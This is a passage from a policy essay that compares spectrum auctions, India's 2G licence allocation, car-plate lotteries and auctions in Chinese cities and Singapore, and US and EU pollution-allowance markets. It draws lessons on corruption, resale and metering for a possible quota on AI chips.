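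The FCC ruled that DISH controlled both companies and refused the discounts. The companies contested this for years and lost. But they avoided paying full price for everything by keeping about 500 licences and defaulting on 197 others, including valuable ones in New York, Chicago and Boston. They had bid 3.4 billion dollars for those 197, and the penalty was 15 percent of that, or 516 million.

The FCC did not resell those licences until June 2026, partly because of the lawsuits and partly because its authority to hold auctions had lapsed. Neenan (2026), in *AWS-3 Re-Auction Clears $2.9 Billion*, reports that DISH's parent company, EchoStar, would have owed more if the sale had raised less than $2.9 billion. It raised $3.57 billion, and in July the FCC (2026) confirmed that the final settlement payment was zero. The frequencies had been in the FCC's inventory for eleven years, but the default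 rule charges only for a fall in price, not for delay, so a rising market can cancel much of the cost of breaking a promise to buy.

The FCC now caps a small business's total discount at 25 million dollars, measures its revenue over five years and bars most joint bidding agreements. Buyers in the 2026 sale claimed a total of only 541,250 dollars in discounts, according to the FCC's *Auction 113*. A chip auction with a reserved share or a discount for start-ups would create the same temptation, and officials would need to know who was financing each bidder before letting it take part.

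### India's first come, first served licences

In 2001 India auctioned mobile phone licences, and the winning bids totalled 16.58 billion rupees nationwide. In 2008 the telecommunications department charged the same amount for a new nationwide licence, which included an initial allotment of second-generation (2G) spectrum. By then India had more than 200 million mobile subscribers, up from a few million in 2001. The telecoms regulator had advised against an auction, partly because established operators had got their spectrum cheaply and newcomers would have to compete with them.

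Because the price was so low, the order of the queue decided who got a licence worth far more than it cost, and officials changed the order. In September 2007 the department announced that it would accept applications until 1 October, and it received 575. On 10 January 2008 it announced that it would consider only those that had arrived by 25 September, which eliminated hundreds. The same afternoon it summoned the remaining applicants at short notice to collect letters of intent. It then gave priority to the firms that met the conditions in the letter first, instead of those that had applied first. One condition was payment, so a firm with its bank drafts ready could jump ahead.

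India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reported in November 2010 that 13 applicants held bank drafts dated before the department announced the cut-off. It also found that 85 of the 122 new licences went to companies that did not meet the eligibility conditions.

The auditor's estimates of what the government had lost caused a political crisis, and they varied threefold depending on the price it used for comparison:

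| Price used for comparison | Estimated loss (billion rupees) |
|---|---|
| What foreign investors paid for a stake in Unitech's phone company | 577 |
| What one applicant, S Tel, had offered the government | 674 |
| What foreign investors paid for a stake in Swan Telecom | 696 |
| What third-generation (3G) spectrum fetched at auction in 2010 | 1,766 |

Newspapers and opposition politicians seized on the largest figure, about 39 billion dollars. Only 1,025 billion rupees of this was for the 122 new licences. The rest was for extra spectrum and permissions that existing operators had received. The comparison with 3G prices also inflated the estimate, because 3G spectrum carries data better and the market had grown between 2008 and the 2010 auction. That auction sold only three or four licences in each region, while the department had issued many more in 2008, so an auction of all of them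 would have fetched less for each.

The investors' prices are also weak evidence. The Norwegian operator Telenor agreed to pay about 61 billion rupees for newly issued shares that gave it roughly two-thirds of Unitech's phone company. That price valued the whole company at about 92 billion, including the 61 billion Telenor was putting in. Without that money the company was worth about 30 billion, nearly twice the roughly 16.5 billion it had paid for its licences. A telecoms minister appointed after the scandal said in 2011 that the government had lost nothing, because cheap licences had served its policy of spreading phone use. Investigators put the loss at about 310 billion rupees.

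The 2010 auction shows that the method of allocation mattered a great deal, although it can't be used to calculate the exact loss in 2008. India sold the 3G spectrum in simultaneous ascending rounds, much as the FCC does. After 34 days and 183 rounds, a nationwide block sold for 167.5 billion rupees, nearly five times the minimum price and, per unit of spectrum, about nine times the 2008 price. No firm could gain by reaching a ministry first. The main complaint afterwards was that operators had borrowed too much to pay for the spectrum.

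### Cancelling licences without proving a bribe

On 2 February 2012 India's Supreme Court cancelled all 122 licences. It held that the department had acted arbitrarily and so violated the constitution's guarantee of equality. The judges also criticised first come, first served, because anyone with access to people in power could hear of a coming allocation early and get to the front of the queue. They thought an auction was perhaps the best way to allocate scarce public resources. In September a larger panel of the court advised that the constitution allows other methods as long as the government does not choose arbitrarily.

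Prosecutors alleged that A. Raja, the minister in charge in 2008, had conspired with officials and executives to favour certain companies, and that a payment of 2 billion rupees to a television channel linked to his party was a bribe. Raja said he had followed existing policy, and the defendants said the payment was a loan that the channel had repaid. On 21 December 2017 a special court acquitted all the accused. The judge, O. P. Saini, found that the prosecution had not proved its case and wrote that some people had created a scam by arranging selected facts and exaggerating them. Investigators appealed, and in March 2024 the Delhi High Court agreed to hear the case.

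These results are compatible because the courts were answering different questions. A conviction required proof that particular people had made a corrupt bargain. The Supreme Court needed only the department's announcements, its rules and the dates on which it had acted to cancel the licences. Similarly, the FCC withdrew a television channel in Miami although no jury had convicted anyone, and it refused the discounts to Northstar and SNR based on their contracts with DISH.

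Cancellation of this kind depends on a published rule. Indian officials had announced one deadline and applied another, which anyone could check. When officials decide each application on its merits, a favour and an honest judgement can produce the same paperwork. US export licensing decisions are even harder to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the general law that lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions.

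Cancelling licences also hurts people who had no part in the original decision. Telenor bought its stake after the department had issued the licences, and its Indian business had to bid for spectrum again in November 2012 to keep operating in part of the country. That auction raised only about 94 billion rupees, a third of the government's target, and nobody bid for Delhi or Mumbai at the high minimum price. Yet the risk of cancellation somewhat deters corruption, because investors who expect courts to cancel doubtful licences will pay less for them, which reduces what an applicant can gain from a favour.

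## Car licence plates in Beijing, Shanghai and Singapore

Winners of the American cellular lotteries could sell their licences to phone companies. Beijing has rationed cars by lottery since 2011, but it forbids winners to sell or rent out their plates. Shanghai and Singapore also cap the number of cars, but auction the permits. The three cities allow a comparison of lotteries and auctions for the same good, and Beijing also shows what people do when the law forbids resale.

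### One lottery and two auctions

Beijing's government announced its cap on new plates on 23 December 2010, when rush-hour traffic on the main roads had slowed to about 15 miles an hour. From January it gave away about 20,000 plates a month. In the first draw 187,420 people competed for 17,600 private plates, and by the end of 2013 the odds had fallen to one in a hundred. In the June 2026 draw, 528,855 families and 2,546,598 individuals competed for 9,600 plates, according to 裴 (2026), *北京今年首期油车指标超五成归“无车家庭”* (in Chinese). Families without a car made about a sixth of the applications but won more than half of the plates, so the city evidently weights the draw in their favour.

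An owner who scraps a car keeps the plate for the next one, so the lottery limits only people who don't already have a plate. The low odds of winning encourage people to enter before they need a car. Liu, Li and Shen estimate that Beijing households enter at least four years earlier, on average, than they would if there were no cap. Each early entrant lengthens the wait for people who need a car now. They attribute more than half of the lottery's total cost to households' differing needs over time and the early entry that results.

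Shanghai auctioned its first plate in 1986 and has held the auctions online since 2008. About 10,000 plates go on sale each month. Bidders have an hour to enter a single bid, and can see the lowest bid that would currently win. In the next half hour they may change their bid twice, but only to an amount within 300 yuan of that lowest winning bid. Winners pay what they bid. The average price passed 92,000 yuan in March 2013, more than many small cars cost.

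Singapore auctions a certificate of entitlement that expires after ten years. On 18 November 2026 a certificate for a smaller car sold for 130,100 Singapore dollars, according to CNA's *COE premiums close mostly lower in latest bidding exercise* (2026), or about 13,000 dollars a year before the cost of the car. When a certificate expires, the government can sell the permission again at the new price or withhold it to reduce traffic. Shanghai gives up that option, since a driver who paid the average price of 23,370 yuan there in January 2008 could keep the plate through several cars. By 2013 a new plate cost four times as much.

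### What Beijing's lottery cost

A lottery allocates plates regardless of how much each household values them. Suppose a city has two plates, and four households value one at 100,000, 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 yuan. An auction gives the plates to the first two households, who value them at 160,000 yuan in total. A lottery produces 100,000 yuan of value on average, 60,000 less. But richer households may drive more. If the first two would each cause 40,000 yuan of congestion and pollution and the other two 20,000 each, the auction would cause 80,000 yuan of harm and the lottery 60,000 on average, which would offset 20,000 of the lottery's loss. If driving by the first two did much more damage, the lottery would be better overall.

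Li (2018), in *Better Lucky Than Rich?*, measured both effects for Beijing. The difficulty was that nobody there could lawfully sell a plate, so there were no prices to observe. Shanjun Li, an economist then at Cornell University, worked out what plates were worth from the cars people bought. Li's 2014 working version of *Better Lucky Than Rich?* sets out the steps:

1. Li collected monthly sales of 1,769 car models in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Nanjing from 2008 to 2012, along with household incomes and a survey of new-car buyers.
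2. Tianjin and Nanjing had no cap, and their sales had followed Beijing's closely before 2011. Li used them to estimate how many cars Beijing would have bought without the lottery.
3. In Shanghai, a first-time buyer paid for the plate as well as the car. The sales lost there showed how strongly a higher price puts buyers off, and the survey showed that richer households mind it less.
4. With these estimates, Li simulated thousands of households and calculated how much better off each would be with its favourite car than with none. That is the most it would pay for a plate.

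The model predicted a market price of 53,020 yuan in Shanghai for 2012, and the lowest winning bid there was 52,800. For Beijing it predicted 82,210 yuan. The working version gives these results for the 259,800 plates Beijing issued that year, in billions of yuan:

| | Auction | Lottery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the plates to the people who get them | 48.4 | 5.4 | 43.0 |
| Harm to others over 15 years | 40.2 | 33.0 | 7.2 |
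| Net benefit | 8.1 | −27.6 | 35.8 |

The lottery captured only 11 percent of the possible value because households valued plates so differently. Some would have paid more than 200,000 yuan and many would have paid very little. The lottery did less harm than an auction would have, since auction winners would have driven slightly less fuel-efficient cars and covered about 19,800 kilometres a year, against 17,760 for lottery winners. In the published version, Li lowered the estimate of the net loss to 30 billion yuan, or nearly 5 billion dollars.

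The negative figure for the lottery means that, on these assumptions, the plates Beijing gave out harmed other residents more than they benefited their holders. Li calculated that a quota about half the size would have been best. The city cut its quota to 150,000 in 2014.

*The Welfare Cost of Beijing's Lottery Policy*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, used a survey instead of sales records and puts the gain from switching to an auction at about 20 billion yuan. This is a third less than Li's estimate, but both methods indicate a large loss. Li's figure is probably somewhat too high, because the model assumes that lottery winners keep their plates.

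### The case against selling plates

Most Beijing residents did not want an auction when the city's statistical bureau surveyed 800 of them in 2013. Nearly 70 percent thought the lottery needed improving, but only 7.7 percent of those wanted to replace it with an auction. The obvious worry was that the rich would get all the plates. Even under the lottery, households earning more than 144,000 yuan bought more than a fifth of the city's new cars in 2012, though they made up under 4 percent of its population.

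A city can spend the auction money on people who lose out, but this can compensate the poor as a group without helping those who most need to drive. Li estimated that an auction in Beijing would have raised about 20 billion yuan in 2012, more than the whole subsidy to public transport. Split equally among the city's roughly seven million households, that would be about 3,000 yuan each, and a poor family that needed a car would still face a price of 82,210 yuan for a plate. Guangzhou, Tianjin, Hangzhou and Shenzhen have compromised by selling some of their plates and giving away the rest by lottery.

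Shanghai's 300-yuan limit on changes to bids is meant to keep prices steady, but it weakens the auction's main advantage, which is that plates go to the people who value them most. Suppose the lowest winning bid is 80,000 yuan and two people are just below it, one willing to pay 81,000 and the other 200,000. Neither can offer more than 80,300, so the plate may go to whoever times the last bid better. That gives bidders a reason to hire someone faster. Laboratory experiments by Liao and Holt, which Li describes, found that people bid well below what a plate was worth to them under these rules, and that those who valued it most underbid by the most. For this reason, Li compared Beijing's lottery with a standard auction rather than with Shanghai's.

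Shanghai's earlier auctions favoured the local car industry. In 1998 the city set a minimum bid of 20,000 yuan for buyers of cars made in Shanghai and 100,000 yuan for buyers of cars made elsewhere. Hubei, a province with a large car industry, retaliated by charging buyers of Shanghai brands an extra 70,000 yuan. Shanghai removed the minimum for Chinese-made cars in 2000. Chinese writers also questioned whether the city had any right to sell plates. *Analyzing the prices of the most expensive sheet iron* (2010), a study of Shanghai's plate prices, cites several such articles from 2004 and 2005.

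Singapore sells separate certificates for smaller and larger cars, but this has not kept small cars cheap. By 21 October, the smaller-car certificate had cost more than the larger-car one at four sales in 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Latest COE results 2026* (2026). CNA's *Category A COE premium hits record S$139,001 in latest bidding exercise* (2026) reports that it reached a record 139,001 Singapore dollars on 4 November, more than 6,000 above the larger-car certificate.

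Wong (2026), in *COE*, attributes this year's rise to Chinese car brands, which are popular because they are good value. A cheaper car leaves its buyer with more to bid for the certificate. If a buyer will spend 200,000 dollars in total and the price of the car falls from 80,000 to 60,000, he can bid 140,000 instead of 120,000. When many buyers do the same, most of the saving goes to the government. Dealers told Wong that the record price had put customers off, and the price fell by almost 9,000 dollars at the next sale. Dealers have their own reason to complain, since the more customers spend on the certificate, the less dealers can charge for the car.

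### Plates that change hands anyway

Under Beijing's rules, a lottery winner who values a plate at 20,000 yuan cannot sell it to a neighbour who values it at 100,000. Any price in between would make both better off, and people found ways to trade. In a 2014 Reuters report, *New car plate restrictions fuel Beijing black market*, Shen and Takada found prices as high as 33,000 dollars, almost double the price of China's best-selling car.

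Most of these deals seem to be rentals, in which the winner remains the registered owner while someone else pays for the car and drives it. One company advertised for lottery winners whose plates were about to expire. The winner would buy a car the company chose and rent it to the company, keeping the plate and earning a steady income.

Others got plates through sham marriages. Beijing lets spouses transfer plates to each other, so a buyer could marry a plate holder, take over the plate and then divorce, as Zuo describes in *Drivers in Beijing get fake married for a licence plate*. Online vendors arranged such marriages for up to 160,000 yuan, according to Sixth Tone's *Beijing Residents Seek Shotgun Weddings to Obtain License Plates*.

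Li thought hidden transfers were unlikely to be widespread, because the registered owner stays liable for fines, fees and accidents. The economists Øystein Daljord, Guillaume Pouliot, Mandy Hu and Junji Xiao found a way to check. People who trade plates hide the deal, but the price of the car they buy is on record. In an example from their article on VoxChina, a website about research on China's economy, people buy 60,000 cheap cars and 20,000 expensive ones before a lottery. The city then issues 40,000 plates at random, which should lead to 30,000 cheap cars and 10,000 expensive ones. If the records instead show 10,000 cheap and 30,000 expensive, at least 20,000 plates must have passed from people who would have bought a cheap car to people who wanted an expensive one.

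This method gives a minimum, because it misses any trade between two people who would have bought the same car. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026), a survey of the mathematics involved, calls this minimum sharp, meaning that the price data cannot justify a higher one.

The average price of a new car in Beijing rose by about 20 percent after the lottery began, while nearby Tianjin and Shijiazhuang had no such rise. Each model cost the same as before, so the average rose because people were buying more expensive cars. Tianjin's average rose by a similar amount in 2014, when the city began to auction 44 percent of its plates, which shifted them towards richer buyers. Daljord and his co-authors conclude that people illegally traded at least 11 percent of Beijing's plates.

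The method assumes that tastes stayed the same. A family allowed only one car might choose a better one, and about half of Beijing's new cars in 2012 went to people who did not need a new plate, many of them owners replacing an old car. Either could raise the average price without any illegal trade, so the 11 percent is a minimum only if the comparison accounts for both effects.

Illegal trading also has high transaction costs, because the buyer has to find a seller, trust a stranger to remain the legal owner of his car, and risk losing it if they fall out. The four economists estimated in 2021 that these costs consumed 61 to 82 percent of the gains from the trades that took place. If a plate is worth 100,000 yuan more to the buyer than to the seller, they keep only 18,000 to 39,000 yuan of that between them. An earlier version of their work put the loss at 7 to 28 percent of the potential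 gains, so the size of the loss is much less certain than the existence of the trade. Because of these high costs, the black market recovered little of the loss that Li measured.

A ban on resale works only if the expense and risk of hiding a deal outweigh how much more the permit is worth to someone else than to its holder. People rented licence plates even though cars must display them in public. Renting out a chip is easier to hide because the user can be in another country.

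Beijing was still punishing plate rental in November 2026, when it named six people who had rented plates out or rented them from others, and barred them from applying for three years (京报网's *北京通报：6人出租、承租“京牌”指标，三年内不予受理申请* (2026), in Chinese). The same month, the city's courts sold 506 seized cars with their plates, and more than 11,000 people bid, according to 京报网's *超1.1万人竞拍！2026年第二期京牌小客车司法处置结果出炉* (2026).

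Legal resale would end the black market, as the VoxChina article notes. A column from the business school CKGSB suggests either keeping the lottery and allowing resale, or auctioning the plates and spending the money on poorer households or public transport. Resale would leave the money with the permit holders, as it did with Hong Kong's textile quota. At Li's estimated price, each lottery winner would get about 82,000 yuan and the losers would get nothing. Resale would also attract entrants who don't plan to drive, much as the American cellular lotteries attracted people with no intention of running a phone network.

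### The traffic chief's special plates

When Beijing's plate lottery began, Song Jianguo ran the police bureau that issued the plates. In November 2015 a court jailed him for life for taking nearly 24 million yuan in bribes, and a higher court rejected his appeal, according to 北京青年报's *北京法院审判信息网近日公布了宋建国受贿罪执行裁定书* (2016) (in Chinese). His son, also a police officer, received 20 years, and courts jailed at least ten other people, according to Shanghai Daily's *Ex-traffic chief jailed for bribery*.

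ChinaFile's *How a Beijing Traffic Cop Lined His Pockets* reports that the plates Song sold came from outside the lottery. They were "Jing A" plates, which the city reserves for certain senior government and Communist Party vehicles and which let drivers park where others cannot. Investigators said he arranged them without the formal application process, in some months for dozens of drivers. In December 2012 Chinese newspapers had alleged that his son and his secretary were selling plates to people who had lost the lottery, or cheating in the draw itself (Shanghai Daily's *Traffic official facing bribery charges*). Police denied at the time that investigators were targeting Song. The findings ChinaFile reports against him do not include rigging the draw.

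Much of the money reached Song as art commissions rather than direct payment for plates. An art dealer paid Song more than 15 million yuan for introducing buyers. One buyer, the chairman of a taxi company that got two Jing A plates through Song, spent 90 million yuan on more than 100 paintings and testified that he had been reluctant to refuse the recommendation. Song's lawyer said the commissions had nothing to do with bribery.

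A fair lottery protects only the permits it allocates. Beijing's officials could not easily sell a winning place, because the city publishes the winners' names, but they could sell an exemption that few outsiders could check. A chip quota would probably also have exemptions, for defence or government research, and the officials who certified them would have something just as valuable to sell. Publishing every permit issued, including the exempt ones, would let outsiders compare the permits with the lottery results.

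## Pollution allowances in the United States and Europe

The US government publishes the number of free permits it gives each power station to emit sulphur dioxide, the gas from burning coal that causes most acid rain. J. J. Keller's *Initial allocations for phase I and phase II* (2025) reproduces the official table, which lists permits by boiler. The first boiler at the Colbert plant in Alabama received 13,213 permits a year from 1995 to 1999, and the government held back another 357 to sell. Congress created this programme in 1990, and it became the model for later cap-and-trade systems, including the European Union's. In these systems, a government limits total pollution, divides the total into permits called allowances, and lets firms buy and sell them.

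### A cap, an account and a meter

An American allowance lets its holder emit one ton of sulphur dioxide in the year of issue or any later year. The programme covered 261 of the dirtiest generating units from 1995 and almost every fossil-fuel power station from 2000. The permanent cap is 8.95 million allowances a year.

Trading reduces the cost of meeting the cap. Suppose two plants each emit 10,000 tons and each receive 5,000 allowances. Cutting a ton costs 100 dollars at the first plant and 500 at the second. If each cuts 5,000 tons, they spend 3 million dollars in total. If the first plant cuts all 10,000 tons and sells its allowances to the second for 300 dollars each, the cuts cost 1 million, and each owner is a million dollars better off than without the trade.

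The law leaves officials little to decide once they have issued the allowances. The U.S. Code sets out most of the procedure:

1. Each operator must run a monitor that continuously measures the sulphur dioxide leaving the smokestack.
2. If the data are missing and the operator cannot otherwise prove what the plant emitted, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats it as having run without pollution controls for the whole gap.
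3. After the year ends, operators have 60 days to buy any allowances they lack. The EPA then cancels one for each ton emitted.
4. An operator who is still short owes a fixed fine per ton, and the EPA takes the missing tons out of the next year's allowances.

Congress set the fine at 2,000 dollars and linked it to inflation. It is about 5,200 dollars for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025). The operator owes it "without demand", so it cannot escape the fine by bribing an official not to impose it.

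The EPA also auctions 2.8 percent of the allowances each year and returns the money to the utilities. New power companies had worried that established ones would refuse to sell their allowances at any price. Anyone may bid, including brokers and environmental groups that want to keep allowances out of use, and the EPA may not set a minimum price (EPA 2026).

### How Congress shared out the allowances

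Congress gave away nearly all the allowances, and it expected them to be worth about 5 billion dollars a year. It used grandfathering, and the main formula from 2000 was

allowances = fuel × min(rate, 1.2) / 2,000,

where "fuel" is the average heat a unit burned each year from 1985 to 1987, in millions of British thermal units, and "rate" is the pounds of sulphur dioxide it emitted per million units of heat in 1985. A plant that burned 50 million of these units at a rate of 3 had been emitting 75,000 tons a year and received 30,000 allowances. A cleaner plant of the same size with a rate of 0.8 received 20,000, enough to carry on as before. The base years were over by the time Congress acted, so no utility could burn extra coal to increase its claim, as Indian factory owners had built idle plant to get more imported steel.

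Legislators added about 30 provisions to this formula. Joskow and Schmalensee, in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (1998), searched for conditions that only a few plants could meet:

| Condition in the law | Who met it |
|---|---|
| Population growth above 25 percent from 1980 to 1988, and more than 30 million kilowatts of generating capacity | Florida |
| A small, dirty unit that opened before the end of 1965, in a system of 250 to 450 megawatts with fewer than 78,000 customers | Springfield, Missouri |
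| A large unit burning lignite, a low-grade coal, in a state that met all federal air standards | North Dakota |
| A utility selling electricity, steam and gas to one city and one adjoining county, or a state authority serving the same area | Consolidated Edison and the state power authority, New York |

A North Dakota senator chaired the committee responsible for the bill. In the programme's first phase, Congress also gave allowances to two Wisconsin units that had closed in 1988, so their owners did not need the allowances and could sell them.

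After applying the special provisions, the EPA had to scale nearly all allocations down to a fixed total, which cut them by about 9.6 percent. A favour to one utility therefore reduced the others' allowances but did not allow more pollution.

To measure how far politics had moved the allocation, Joskow and Schmalensee compared it with the average of three simpler formulas. California received three times as many allowances as it would have under that average, a gain of 61,727 a year, and New York gained 58,992. West Virginia lost 93,666 and Pennsylvania 88,052. The 14 states that lost most gave up about 414,000 allowances a year, or 4.5 percent of the total, worth about 225 million dollars at the value Congress expected. The true effect of lobbying was probably larger, because the simpler formulas were also products of politics. Cutting every plant's emissions by the same percentage would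 have treated the dirtiest states much better.

The states that lost out were mostly coal states that had fought the law hardest, perhaps because their representatives cared more about miners than allowances. West Virginia's Robert Byrd proposed a generous aid package for miners, which failed in the Senate by one vote. States with close elections or senior members on the House committee tended to do better, but the simplest models based on pollution and political influence explained only 18 to 40 percent of the differences between states. Both economists were involved in the programme, Schmalensee by helping to prepare the government's proposals and Joskow by sitting on the EPA's advisory committee.

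Senators and officials settled most of the terms in closed meetings, and neither house held a recorded vote on the allocation. But they had to write the result into a public law, so two economists could later identify who had gained. Lobbyists had one main chance to influence the allocation. Afterwards the EPA published its calculations for 3,842 existing and planned units, so an official who wanted to sell a plant extra allowances would have had to alter figures that every rival could check.

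### Perfect compliance and worthless permits

In 2008, all 3,572 units in the programme held enough allowances to cover their emissions, according to Power Magazine's *EPA*. EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* (2023) reports 100 percent compliance for 2022. The 2008 result is better evidence that the system works, because an allowance cost about 179 dollars at the time and cheating would have saved a substantial amount.

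By 2022 allowances were almost worthless. Power stations emitted 852,000 tons that year, less than a tenth of the cap. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, blame the collapse of the market on court decisions and newer regulations. In the EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction*, a single bidder bought all 125,000 allowances for current use at one cent each, or 1,250 dollars in total. The EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* records no bids. Much of the improvement in air quality came from the later regulations rather than from allowance trading, and railway deregulation also contributed by making low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport.

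The collapse also shows that such permits are risky to hold. Under the law, an allowance is not property, so Congress can cancel it without compensation. A firm that had saved thousands of allowances lost nearly everything it had paid for them.

### Europe's free permits and windfall profits

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) has capped carbon dioxide from power stations and heavy industry since 2005. In its first phase, which ended in 2007, each national government decided how many allowances its firms would get and had to give away at least 95 percent of them. Governments had poor records of past emissions and relied heavily on what companies told them. Companies could get more allowances by predicting high emissions, and governments had little reason to be stricter than their neighbours.

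In spring 2006 the first verified emissions figures showed that firms had received more allowances than they needed. Within weeks the price of an allowance fell from about 30 euros to less than half that. Firms couldn't carry these allowances into the next phase, and by the end of 2007 the price was close to zero.

Power companies profited while the allowance price was high. Suppose a gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity, and an allowance for one tonne sells for 20 euros. Generating a megawatt-hour uses up allowances the owner could have sold for 8 euros, so he will generate only if the electricity price rises to cover this. If his plant sets the market price, every customer pays 8 euros more per megawatt-hour. Because the owner got his allowances free, he keeps the 8 euros as a windfall profit, a gain the firm did nothing to earn. Jos Sijm, Karsten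 Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in 2006 that generators in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60 to 100 percent of the value of their allowances.

American utilities had less opportunity to do this in the 1990s, because state regulators based most utilities' electricity prices on their actual costs. An AI company selling computing power faces no such regulator. If it received a free chip quota, it would probably charge as much as customers would pay, as Hong Kong's quota holders did with trousers.

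Since 2013 most European power companies have had to buy their allowances at auction. Auctioning takes back the gas plant's 8 euros without raising the electricity price again. A nuclear plant keeps its gain, because it sells at the same higher price and needs no allowances. The system raised 38.8 billion euros in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU power, industry emissions fall as carbon trading system expands*.

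### One price for identical permits

The EU sells permits in uniform-price auctions. Bidders submit sealed bids, and every winner pays the lowest accepted bid, as importers did at Ghana's first currency auction.

Massachusetts uses this kind of auction for its own limit on carbon dioxide from power stations. Potomac Economics (2026), which monitors the sales, reports that in March ten bidders asked for 2.8 times the 716,404 allowances on offer. All the allowances sold, at 30 dollars each, which raised about 21.5 million dollars.

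In the EPA's sulphur auctions, by contrast, winners pay their own bids. EPA's *2006 SO2 Allowance Auction* lists a winning bid of 1,700 dollars, although other bidders got identical allowances for 860.07 dollars. Each winner had to guess the price, though most guessed well, since the average winner paid 883.10 dollars.

A bidder who must pay his own bid gains a lot from learning what his rivals have offered, since he can then bid just enough to win, and a corrupt official can sell him that information. Under a uniform price, the information is worth much less to a small bidder, who can safely bid what a permit is worth to him because his own bid will rarely set the price. But a very large buyer may be able to lower the price of all the permits he still buys by asking for fewer. A few companies buy most AI chips, so a uniform-price chip auction would need a limit on each bidder's share.

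### The industries that kept free allowances

European steel, cement and chemical makers still receive most of their allowances free, because the EU fears that a high carbon price would move production abroad. The number a factory receives depends on a benchmark, the amount of carbon dioxide that an efficient factory emits per tonne of product. If the benchmark is 0.7 tonnes and a factory makes a million tonnes of product, it receives 700,000 allowances. A factory with the same output that emits 0.8 tonnes per tonne must buy another 100,000, and one that emits 0.65 has 50,000 to sell.

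The European Commission, the EU's executive, has to update the benchmarks periodically, so industry can lobby again each time. Under the values for 2026 to 2030, which the Commission settled in June 2026, industry keeps free allowances for about 75 percent of its emissions on average. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks for consultation*, the Commission responded to industry's concerns by continuing to count emissions from electricity use in 14 benchmarks, a decision worth about 4 billion euros to the firms. Carbon Market Watch (2026), a campaign group, calls the free allocation overgenerous and says it weakens the incentive to invest in cleaner production.

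From 2026 the EU is gradually replacing free allowances in some industries with a charge on the carbon in imports. The economic think tank Bruegel expects continued pressure for free allowances, because the charge does not help European firms that compete in export markets.

The surplus has also lasted, with 1,023 million unused allowances in circulation in 2025. A reserve now withdraws some of them by formula. When the surplus is between 833 million and 1,096 million, the reserve takes everything above 833 million, so it will absorb about 190 million by August 2027, mostly by reducing auctions. Officials applying the formula have no favours to sell, but legislators can change it, and traders watch them closely. Allowance prices fell 29 percent over three months in early 2026. *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving*, from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, attributes the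 fall partly to differing expectations about future rules.

### Tax fraud and stolen allowances

The best-known crimes in the European market involved the tax on allowances and the accounts that held them, with little bribery. A seller collects value-added tax from the buyer and passes it to the government, and a business buyer claims it back. From 2008, criminals bought allowances tax-free from other EU countries and resold them at home with the tax added. On a sale of 15 million euros at a 20 percent rate, the seller collected 3 million in tax and disappeared. The buyer, who might be innocent, then reclaimed 3 million that the government had never received.

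Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in December 2009 that governments had lost about 5 billion euros in 18 months, and that fraud accounted for up to 90 percent of trading in some countries. Allowances suited the criminals because they were valuable and could change hands in seconds. France and Britain ended the fraud in their own markets in 2009 by removing the tax from these sales. Other governments made the buyer responsible for paying the tax, so sellers never held the money.

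Thieves also stole allowances from their owners' accounts. National governments kept these accounts, and some protected them with little more than a password. In January 2011, the day after a bomb hoax emptied the office of the Czech registry, a trading firm found about 475,000 of its allowances missing. The Commission suspended transfers across the EU. In 2012 it moved the accounts into a single registry, where a second person must approve a transfer and a delay gives the owner time to stop it. ESMA found no major concerns about the market's integrity in 2025, when trading was worth 777 billion euros.

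A market in chip permits would need similar protection from the start, especially if holders could resell computing time as quickly as Europeans traded carbon allowances.

### What a meter for chips would have to measure

A government could easily copy the sulphur programme's formula and auction for a chip quota, but smokestack monitoring would be harder to copy. It works because a power station can't move, its gas leaves through a known stack, and the law treats a ton of sulphur dioxide the same whoever emits it.

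One option is to count chips, using a register of serial numbers and checks on where each chip is. This would show who owns computing power but not who uses it, since a company with no chips can rent thousands. Another is to read a data centre's electricity meter, but newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. If two data centres each use 10,000 megawatt-hours and one has chips three times as efficient, it has done three times the computing.

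The closest equivalent to a ton of sulphur is probably a chip-hour, adjusted for chip speed. Data centre operators could report chip-hours from their own logs, or governments could require metering built into the chips. Most European factories already use records rather than monitors, calculating their emissions from the fuel and materials they use and paying an approved outside firm to check the result. Inspectors at these private firms could take bribes. In 2022 China's environment ministry accused four consulting firms of falsifying emissions data, or helping others to do so, in the country's carbon market.

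The American rule on missing data would help with self-reported logs. If an operator had no records for 10,000 chips over 30 days, the regulator could assume the chips had run the whole time and charge 7.2 million chip-hours against the operator's quota. An operator could then never gain by losing its logs. But this works only for chips the regulator knows about, because a smuggled chip has no account to charge.

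Chips also improve quickly, so a cap in chip-hours would need regular revision, and each revision would restart the lobbying, as updates to Europe's benchmarks do. Congress could settle most of the sulphur allocation once because a ton of sulphur dioxide is the same in 2026 as it was in 1990.

The comparison with pollution allowances is weakest for export licences. The EPA sells allowances to anyone because it does not matter who holds them, so officials make no eligibility decisions. Chip export rules are meant to keep chips from particular buyers, so officials must still judge who the buyer is, and even a perfect meter would measure only how much compute the buyer had used.

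## Exemptions from US tariffs since 2018

Officials have to judge each request for a tariff exemption on its facts, as they do with applications for export licences. US officials have done this on a large scale since 2018. That March, President Trump put tariffs of 25 percent on many steel imports and 10 percent on many aluminium imports, citing national security under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law. From July he added tariffs on Chinese goods under Section 301 of a 1974 law. BIS, the bureau that licenses AI chip exports, decided exemption requests for the steel and aluminium tariffs, and the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which handles trade negotiations, decided those for the tariffs on Chinese goods.

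An exemption is worth the tariff rate multiplied by the value of the imports. With an exemption from a 25 percent tariff, a firm that buys $20 million of foreign steel a year saves $5 million. If its competitors still pay the tariff, it can match their prices and keep the saving. A steel exemption applied only to the firm that requested it and covered a stated quantity, usually for a year. Any importer of the same product could use an exemption from the tariffs on Chinese goods, so a firm that lobbied for one also helped its rivals.

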